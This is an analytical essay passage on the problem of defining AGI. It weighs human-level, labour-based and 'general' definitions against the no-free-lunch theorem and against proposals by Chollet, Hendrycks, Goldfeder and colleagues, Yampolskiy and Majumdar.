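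In September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI released Astra, Bratton applied the idea to AGI itself. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents "whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model", rather than as a single general-purpose mind. All three writers have posts at Google, but the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its pieces as conversation starters that do not give Google's official view. According to Neely, they describe an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools that only looks like one thing. They also write that a well-coordinated group of models can often outperform a nominally smarter single model.

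This extends the objection from the threshold to the system expected to cross it. People may expect a single artificial mind because each of us seems to be a single mind. If so, someone waiting for one model that can do everything might not notice a network that already can. The fleet of specialists that could write new specialists on request was a simple example of such a network.

The networks that Bratton describes also include people, so labour-based definitions fit them poorly. Grace and colleagues count only what unaided machines can do. A network in which a few hundred people worked with a billion agents would not meet their definition, even if it produced as much as a large country. The restriction makes sense for an economist who wants to know when human labour will no longer be needed, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether something powerful and new had appeared.

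### Against the human norm, but not for "general"

Bratton argues against using humans as the norm, but he does not argue that "general" is the right word. In 2015 he attacked the demand that machines pass as human. In a 2023 lecture he played on the initials AGI by replacing "general" with "generic", and he called the wider field "synthetic intelligence".

Bratton does not object to the word "general." Antikythera's *The Singularity Will Not Be Singular* anticipates "functional general intelligence" that is cheap and widely available, and in 2026 Bratton and colleagues use "AGI" as the ordinary name for what may be coming.

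Bratton therefore gives reasons to drop "human-level" but not to replace it with "general". A reader could accept all of those reasons and still prefer "generic", or want no threshold at all. Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity that must be either above or below the human scale. If they are right, it may be just as hard to find a single point at which a system becomes "general".

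### A swallow's job description

Bratton never directly addresses labour-based definitions, but his best analogy in *Outing A.I.* supports them. He points out, borrowing from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, that aeroplanes do not fly the way birds do, and that nobody tests an aeroplane by trying to convince birds that it is a bird. We judge it by whether it flies. This test judges output, as do labour-based definitions such as Nilsson's.

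Bratton's recent work with Evans and colleagues is even closer to Nilsson's. They point out that a courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever fills them. If roles work like that, we can test whether a machine can fill one without requiring it to resemble the previous occupant. The third step of the objection, if it is a complaint about imitation, therefore does not apply to labour-based definitions.

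However, people designed the slots around what other people can do. A shift lasts about as long as a person can stay alert. Hospitals divide medicine into specialities because no doctor could learn all of it, and nurses write handover notes because they have to go home and sleep. Stairs, steering wheels and tool handles fit human bodies. Institutions add other requirements, such as a signature from somebody a court could punish. A machine can pass a test made up of such jobs without working like a person, but it gets credit only for things that somebody wanted a person to do.

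An analogy with aeroplanes illustrates how much a test like this might miss. If swallows judged flying machines by how much of a swallow's daily work they could do, such as catching insects in the air, landing on a telephone wire and feeding chicks under a roof, they would be judging output alone, regardless of whether a machine had feathers or flapped its wings. An airliner that can carry 300 people across an ocean would still score zero, and a small drone that could catch flies would score much higher.

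Some existing software is like the airliner. An online shop's recommendation engine chooses products for millions of customers at once, which no employee could do. The closest human job is shop assistant, and the engine cannot do most of that job. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes far better than any person, but it would add almost nothing to a score based on jobs.

So the third step holds in a weaker form. A labour-based threshold measures how well machines can do work that people have arranged for people, not just how closely they resemble humans or how capable they are in general. That suits an economist who wants to know which workers a machine could replace. It misleads only someone who takes a low score as proof that a machine can do very little, which is the mistake Bratton found in the history of the Turing test. A machine or fleet of machines that could do nearly every human job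 would have enormous practical capacity, but machines could also have such capacity without meeting that threshold.

That mistake is most likely with definitions that require complete coverage. Under Grace and colleagues' definition, machines that outperformed every scientist, engineer and general would still not be HLMI if they could not do one other job, such as cutting hair. Machines with unusual gaps could more easily meet Zhang and colleagues' 90% threshold, but it still does not count abilities that no job requires.

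Updating the list of tasks as employers rearrange work to suit machines would reduce the bias towards human ways of organising work. But it would bring back the problem that scores can fall even when no machine has got worse.

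## Whether "general" avoids the human yardstick

Goertzel and Bratton give reasons to distrust "human-level", but anyone who prefers "general" has to decide which problems a general machine must handle. No person can handle every possible problem and no machine ever will, but limiting the requirement to problems people care about makes humans the measure again.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv sorted definitions of AGI partly by scope. A definition can cover anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Only the first scope leaves humans out. The last two mention humans, and "anything important" involves them indirectly, because a problem has to be important to somebody, and for now that mostly means people.

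### Every possible problem

No machine can do literally "anything". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that an unlimited class of tasks includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. No program can answer this correctly for every program. Someone could remove the unsolvable tasks, and then others, until a machine could do everything that was left. But the definition would then depend on which tasks were removed, and "universal problem solver" would only mean a machine that is competent within certain limits.

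The no-free-lunch theorem seems to make matters worse. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997, and a single yes-or-no prediction shows how it works. Suppose a program has learned whether each of 99 mushrooms is poisonous and must now predict the answer for a hundredth. Those 99 answers fit either possibility for the last mushroom, poisonous or safe. Predicting "poisonous" is right in one case and wrong in the other, and so is predicting "safe". Averaged over both cases, either prediction is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin without having looked at any mushrooms.

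With two unseen mushrooms there are four possible lists, and averaged across them, every program gets one of the two answers right. Using a pattern in the earlier mushrooms doesn't improve this average. Even if every red mushroom so far was poisonous and the hundredth is red, a program that predicts it is poisonous does no better, on this average, than one that predicts it is safe.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject every definition of AGI that claims true generality. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

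However, the theorem gives both lists equal weight, and in the real world they are not equally likely. If red mushrooms follow the pattern nine times out of ten, the program that expects it to continue is right 90% of the time and its opposite only 10%. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, whereas the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes research by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues that helps to explain this. The laws of physics tend to produce unusually simple patterns, partly because things mostly affect what is near them. If all 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers for 100 mushrooms were equally likely, no animal could learn what to eat, because nearly all of those lists have no pattern that a learner could use.

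The theorem therefore allows for a general learner, but only one that starts with assumptions that suit its world. The argument about energy doesn't rule one out either, because effort spent on one task often helps with others. A person who learns to read can then study law or follow a recipe. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete. Legg and Hutter's definition is a scale, though Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as a pass mark that no finite system could reach. A finite agent could score well on it, because most of the score's weight goes to a handful of very simple environments.

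### General relative to which tasks?

If every learner needs assumptions that suit its world, whether it is general depends partly on the tasks it will meet. Majumdar builds this into a definition. An agent is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency with which each comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, data and time. It must then satisfy nine conditions. The first, breadth, is roughly:

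P(score on a randomly drawn task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the allowed failure rate. If δ is 5%, the agent must pass at least 95% of the tasks it meets.

The central theorem, that generality cannot be a property of an agent alone, has a very short proof. Almost any agent is better at one task than another, say at translating than at juggling. It passes a test of generality if the only tasks are translations and fails if the only task is juggling, though the agent is the same in both cases.

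Majumdar overstates a second result by claiming that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being an AGI. The proof requires a change larger than δ. If δ is 5% and the agent currently fails 1% of the time, it remains broad enough unless more than 4% of the mix shifts from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. Only an agent already close to the limit is as fragile as Majumdar claims. Another of the nine conditions requires access to tools to improve the agent's results, so even an agent that was already perfect without tools would not be an AGI.

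The central theorem is sound but less damaging than it first appears. Whether a vehicle is "all-terrain" also depends on the terrain, and the word is still useful to buyers who know roughly which terrain the maker has in mind. The theorem does not require the tasks to be human ones, either. Chollet uses "universality" for the ability to handle any task that could practically come up in our universe, which would include finding one's way by echoes as well as a bat does. This scope is narrower than every possible problem but broader than the problems people care about, so the dilemma leaves out at least one option.

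A tester still has to choose how many questions to ask about echoes for each question about tax law, because physics doesn't determine the proportions. A human tester could include tasks that no human can do, so human choices need not make human ability the standard. But the tester would have to think of those tasks first, and it is hard to know which ones are missing.

### A million scrambled nerve fibres

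Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2020 that "AGI" and "human-level AI" cannot be synonyms because humans are not general intelligences. He imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. When a customer complains, the makers reply that most people cannot do these things either. This example is fairly weak because most people who went to school can multiply those numbers with a pencil.

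His formal argument is stronger. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Narrow AI systems can already recover passwords from the sound of typing, or tell from a retinal image whether someone smokes. He thinks no unaided human could learn to do these things, so by his definition humans are not general. A machine that could learn only what humans can would be human-level AI, while an AGI could also learn things humans can't.

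He also quotes an example from LeCun. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently shuffled the fibres. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has done the experiment, but his reason is plausible: the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image.

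This is a realistic example of the no-free-lunch theorem. An artificial network that treats all its inputs alike would learn from scrambled images as easily as from normal ones. But it would usually need more normal images than a network that, like the brain, expects neighbouring points to belong together. That expectation helps people see in the ordinary world, but they would be nearly helpless if everything they saw were scrambled.

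An adult could in principle unscramble the fibres by recording which ones tend to switch on together. But a million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair per second would take nearly 16,000 years. Yampolskiy suggests using this kind of calculation to prove that humans cannot learn a task, by estimating how fast people learn and showing that even 120 years would not be enough.

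Humans are therefore not general in Yampolskiy's sense, but no machine can be either, so his definition separates AGI from human-level AI only by making AGI impossible. For any program that predicts a series of yes-or-no answers one at a time, someone can construct a series in which each answer is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program will always be wrong on that series, while a second program that runs the first and reverses its predictions will always be right. Yampolskiy's AGI must have the abilities of every possible narrow AI, and no program of this kind can, because for each one there is another program that succeeds where it fails.

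Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. But a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm. Its guess about the hundredth mushroom would still be right half the time, averaged evenly over both possible answers.

He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that this settles the debate over how quickly AI would advance from one to the other. A definition cannot settle that debate, because if "AGI" means superintelligence, people can still ask how quickly AI would advance from human level to AGI.

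### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. He said "general intelligence" makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. At an earlier event in Paris, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

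LeCun thinks people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, gives a common reply, that humans are still generalists, especially compared with a calculator, even if they are not the best at everything. LeCun's own example counts against part of his claim, because he can imagine the scrambled optic nerve even though he could not learn to see with it.

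Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. LeCun had said that people play chess badly compared with machines. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

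Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in their paper that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. This would be true even if brains could compute anything in principle, which the researchers doubt.

Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean "universal", but allowing unlimited time and memory makes his standard too easy to meet. With unlimited memory, a home computer from 1980 could run any learning program ever written, though perhaps at one step a year. If that were enough, almost any computer with the right software would be a general intelligence. The person with the scrambled nerve could also learn to see, given 16,000 years and enough paper. When people ask whether a machine is general, they usually want to know what it can learn in a reasonable time.

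His remark about invention is more persuasive. Chess itself proves little, because people designed it to suit people. Physics is better evidence, since nobody designed electrons to suit us and no hunter-gatherer needed to understand them. But understanding them took many scientists several generations, which is stronger evidence of what a civilisation can work out than of what one brain can.

### "Superhuman adaptable intelligence"

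Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal that is feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They think definitions based on humans are inconsistent because human ability is not meaningfully general. For example, they question whether the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess. He is extraordinary compared with other people, but an ordinary programmer can write software that plays much better.

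This would refute the claim that humans can do everything well, but "general" seldom means that much. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, and that the belief that humans are general has led people to define AGI as the imitation of humans. Some people have defined it that way, but Goertzel always accepted that no real system would be totally general.

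They call their alternative superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. It must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It does not have to be good at all of these tasks at once. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

The second part of the definition improves on a list of human jobs because it counts abilities that employers have never wanted from people. But SAI still relies on a human yardstick. In the first part, humans determine which tasks count and how well the machine must do them. The second part depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention two possibilities, economic value and agreement within society, and both depend on people. SAI is also no easier to assess than the definitions they reject. They regard testing one skill after another as endless,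 but measuring how fast a machine learns also requires choosing skills for it to learn, from an equally long list.

They also expect specialised systems to outperform broad ones, and think that predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. AlphaFold supports this view, but some of the most impressive results of 2026, in mathematics and freelance work, came from broad models that were not built solely for those tasks. They object to language models partly because errors multiply as the output grows longer. Goertzel made much the same argument in 2023, and the long machine-checked proofs of 2026 are evidence against it.

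### Choosing a human scope openly

One response to the dilemma is to accept humans as the reference and say so. Chollet does this in his 2019 paper, where he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from those it had already met. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent, provided it did not start with more knowledge of the game.

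Chollet separates skill from intelligence because developers can produce skill without intelligence, either by building knowledge into a program, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by giving it enormous amounts of data. He imagines a table that stores a good action for each situation and, when a new situation arises, looks up the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, though it would hardly generalise. He also cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

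Chollet uses "generality" for the ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks across the whole of human experience, and admits that this is general only "in a limited sense". Yampolskiy quotes some of Chollet's examples of human limits. In one, people are good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city next. Chollet concludes that if human intelligence is only a broad ability suited to human tasks, then AI is a "fundamentally anthropocentric pursuit" and humans are the right reference for measuring it.

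Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, although they say their own definition is closest to Chollet's. The phrase seems harmless as long as Chollet states the limit. His scale also extends beyond human level, because a machine could learn human tasks from far less experience than people need, and he sees no reason to think human efficiency is the maximum.

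Chollet's test for this ability is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models can solve almost all of the first version, which is why harder versions followed. It also questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader concern that tying AGI to one class of puzzle may measure a talent for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. This concern applies to the test, not to Chollet's definition, which covers a much wider range of tasks than grid puzzles.

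### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues published in October 2025, refers to humans in much more detail. They define an AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They start from humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also describe their definition as one of "human-level AI", so they treat the two terms as equivalent.

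Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's results in different mental tests go together. It has ten parts, each worth 10% of the score:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
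- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

An AI that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

The breakdown is more useful than the total. A machine with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, even though it could not remember on Tuesday what a colleague had taught it on Monday. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but the theory does not imply that quick reactions matter as much as reasoning.

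Chollet had warned against using such a list as a strict template, because he thought the number and classification of human abilities were still in dispute and perhaps "overly anthropocentric". He would also leave out reading, writing and other abilities that people gain through experience, because a system that learns efficiently can acquire them. He thought a fair test should not depend on fast reactions, which give machines an irrelevant advantage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues score reaction time. Both definitions openly use humans as a reference, but Chollet mainly uses the range of human tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues also use the structure of the human mind and the human standard of performance.

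The theory may also miss abilities that nearly all adults have to the same degree, because psychologists built it from differences between people. Almost everyone knows that a cup still exists when somebody puts a box over it, so a question about this would not help to compare two adults, but it might reveal a serious gap in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding questions about common sense, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

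### Which human?

Anyone who uses humans as the standard still has to choose among them. Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. The proposals that mention humans make very different choices:

| Proposal | Which problems count | Which human sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | None |
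| Yampolskiy | Anything that any agent can learn | None |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | All human tasks, and useful tasks beyond them | "Humans", whom the machine must exceed |
| Chollet | Tasks within human experience | Humans in general |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten human cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |

"Exceed humans" could mean beating a beginner at chess or beating Magnus Carlsen. The difference matters less for a machine that keeps improving, since it may soon pass both, but it could still make a difference of years in when people say the goal has been reached. The percentile scale in "Levels of AGI" handles this better because it specifies what percentage of skilled adults the machine must match.

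"Well-educated adult" is a more specific standard than "humans", but the example questions suggest a particular kind of education. They cover the goals of the American civil rights movement and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and one of the abilities tested is knowledge of English usage. A professor in Kyoto who spoke no English would lose marks, and so would the best-educated person alive in 1900. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for hearing and could not reach 100%. Nobody would conclude from these scores that these people lack general intelligence, and a machine that scores below 100% may have it too.

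The choice of human comparison should depend on the question, because no single comparison suits every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could replace a surgeon should compare it with a surgeon, while someone designing a household assistant may care more about the typical adult. If the worry is that AI could outmanoeuvre a government, no individual is the right comparison, because governments act through thousands of people.

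### Giving up the single goal

In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed that researchers stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and the most relevant here is "generality debt". Researchers can put off deciding what a system is for by saying it will be general, just as programmers take on technical debt when they choose a quick solution that will need more work later.

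They list eight things that researchers have meant by generality. These include the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, whether it can learn new tasks or only perform a set list, and whether it succeeds on data it did not see in training. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a program that handles text, sound and video might use them only to detect advertisements. Until researchers say which kind they mean, nobody can test whether a system has it or decide whether it is worth having. Engineers also normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, which is hard to do if the product is supposed to work everywhere.

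Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes instead of one, and let more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. Setting specific goals would make most of the dispute about "general" and "human-level" unnecessary. A team that wants a robot to learn the layout of any warehouse within a day, for example, has already said which problems count and how well the robot must do, so it needs neither term.

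They consider the objection that better definitions would be enough. They accept that some definitions, such as the one in "Levels of AGI", avoid some of the traps, but they think the term is too hyped for any definition to solve the problem. They also point out that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones.

This is a good argument against organising research around AGI, but a weaker one against keeping the concept. Several companies are trying to build very broad systems regardless of what academics decide, and economists and regulators need a name for the result in order to discuss it. People who focus on specific goals can also miss what happens when one system achieves hundreds of them at once, a possibility that the word "general" highlights.

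Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that if the field does need an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal treats people as the beneficiaries of AI rather than the yardstick for it. But it is even less specific than AGI, and would not help a laboratory choose between working on protein structure prediction and building robots that fold laundry.
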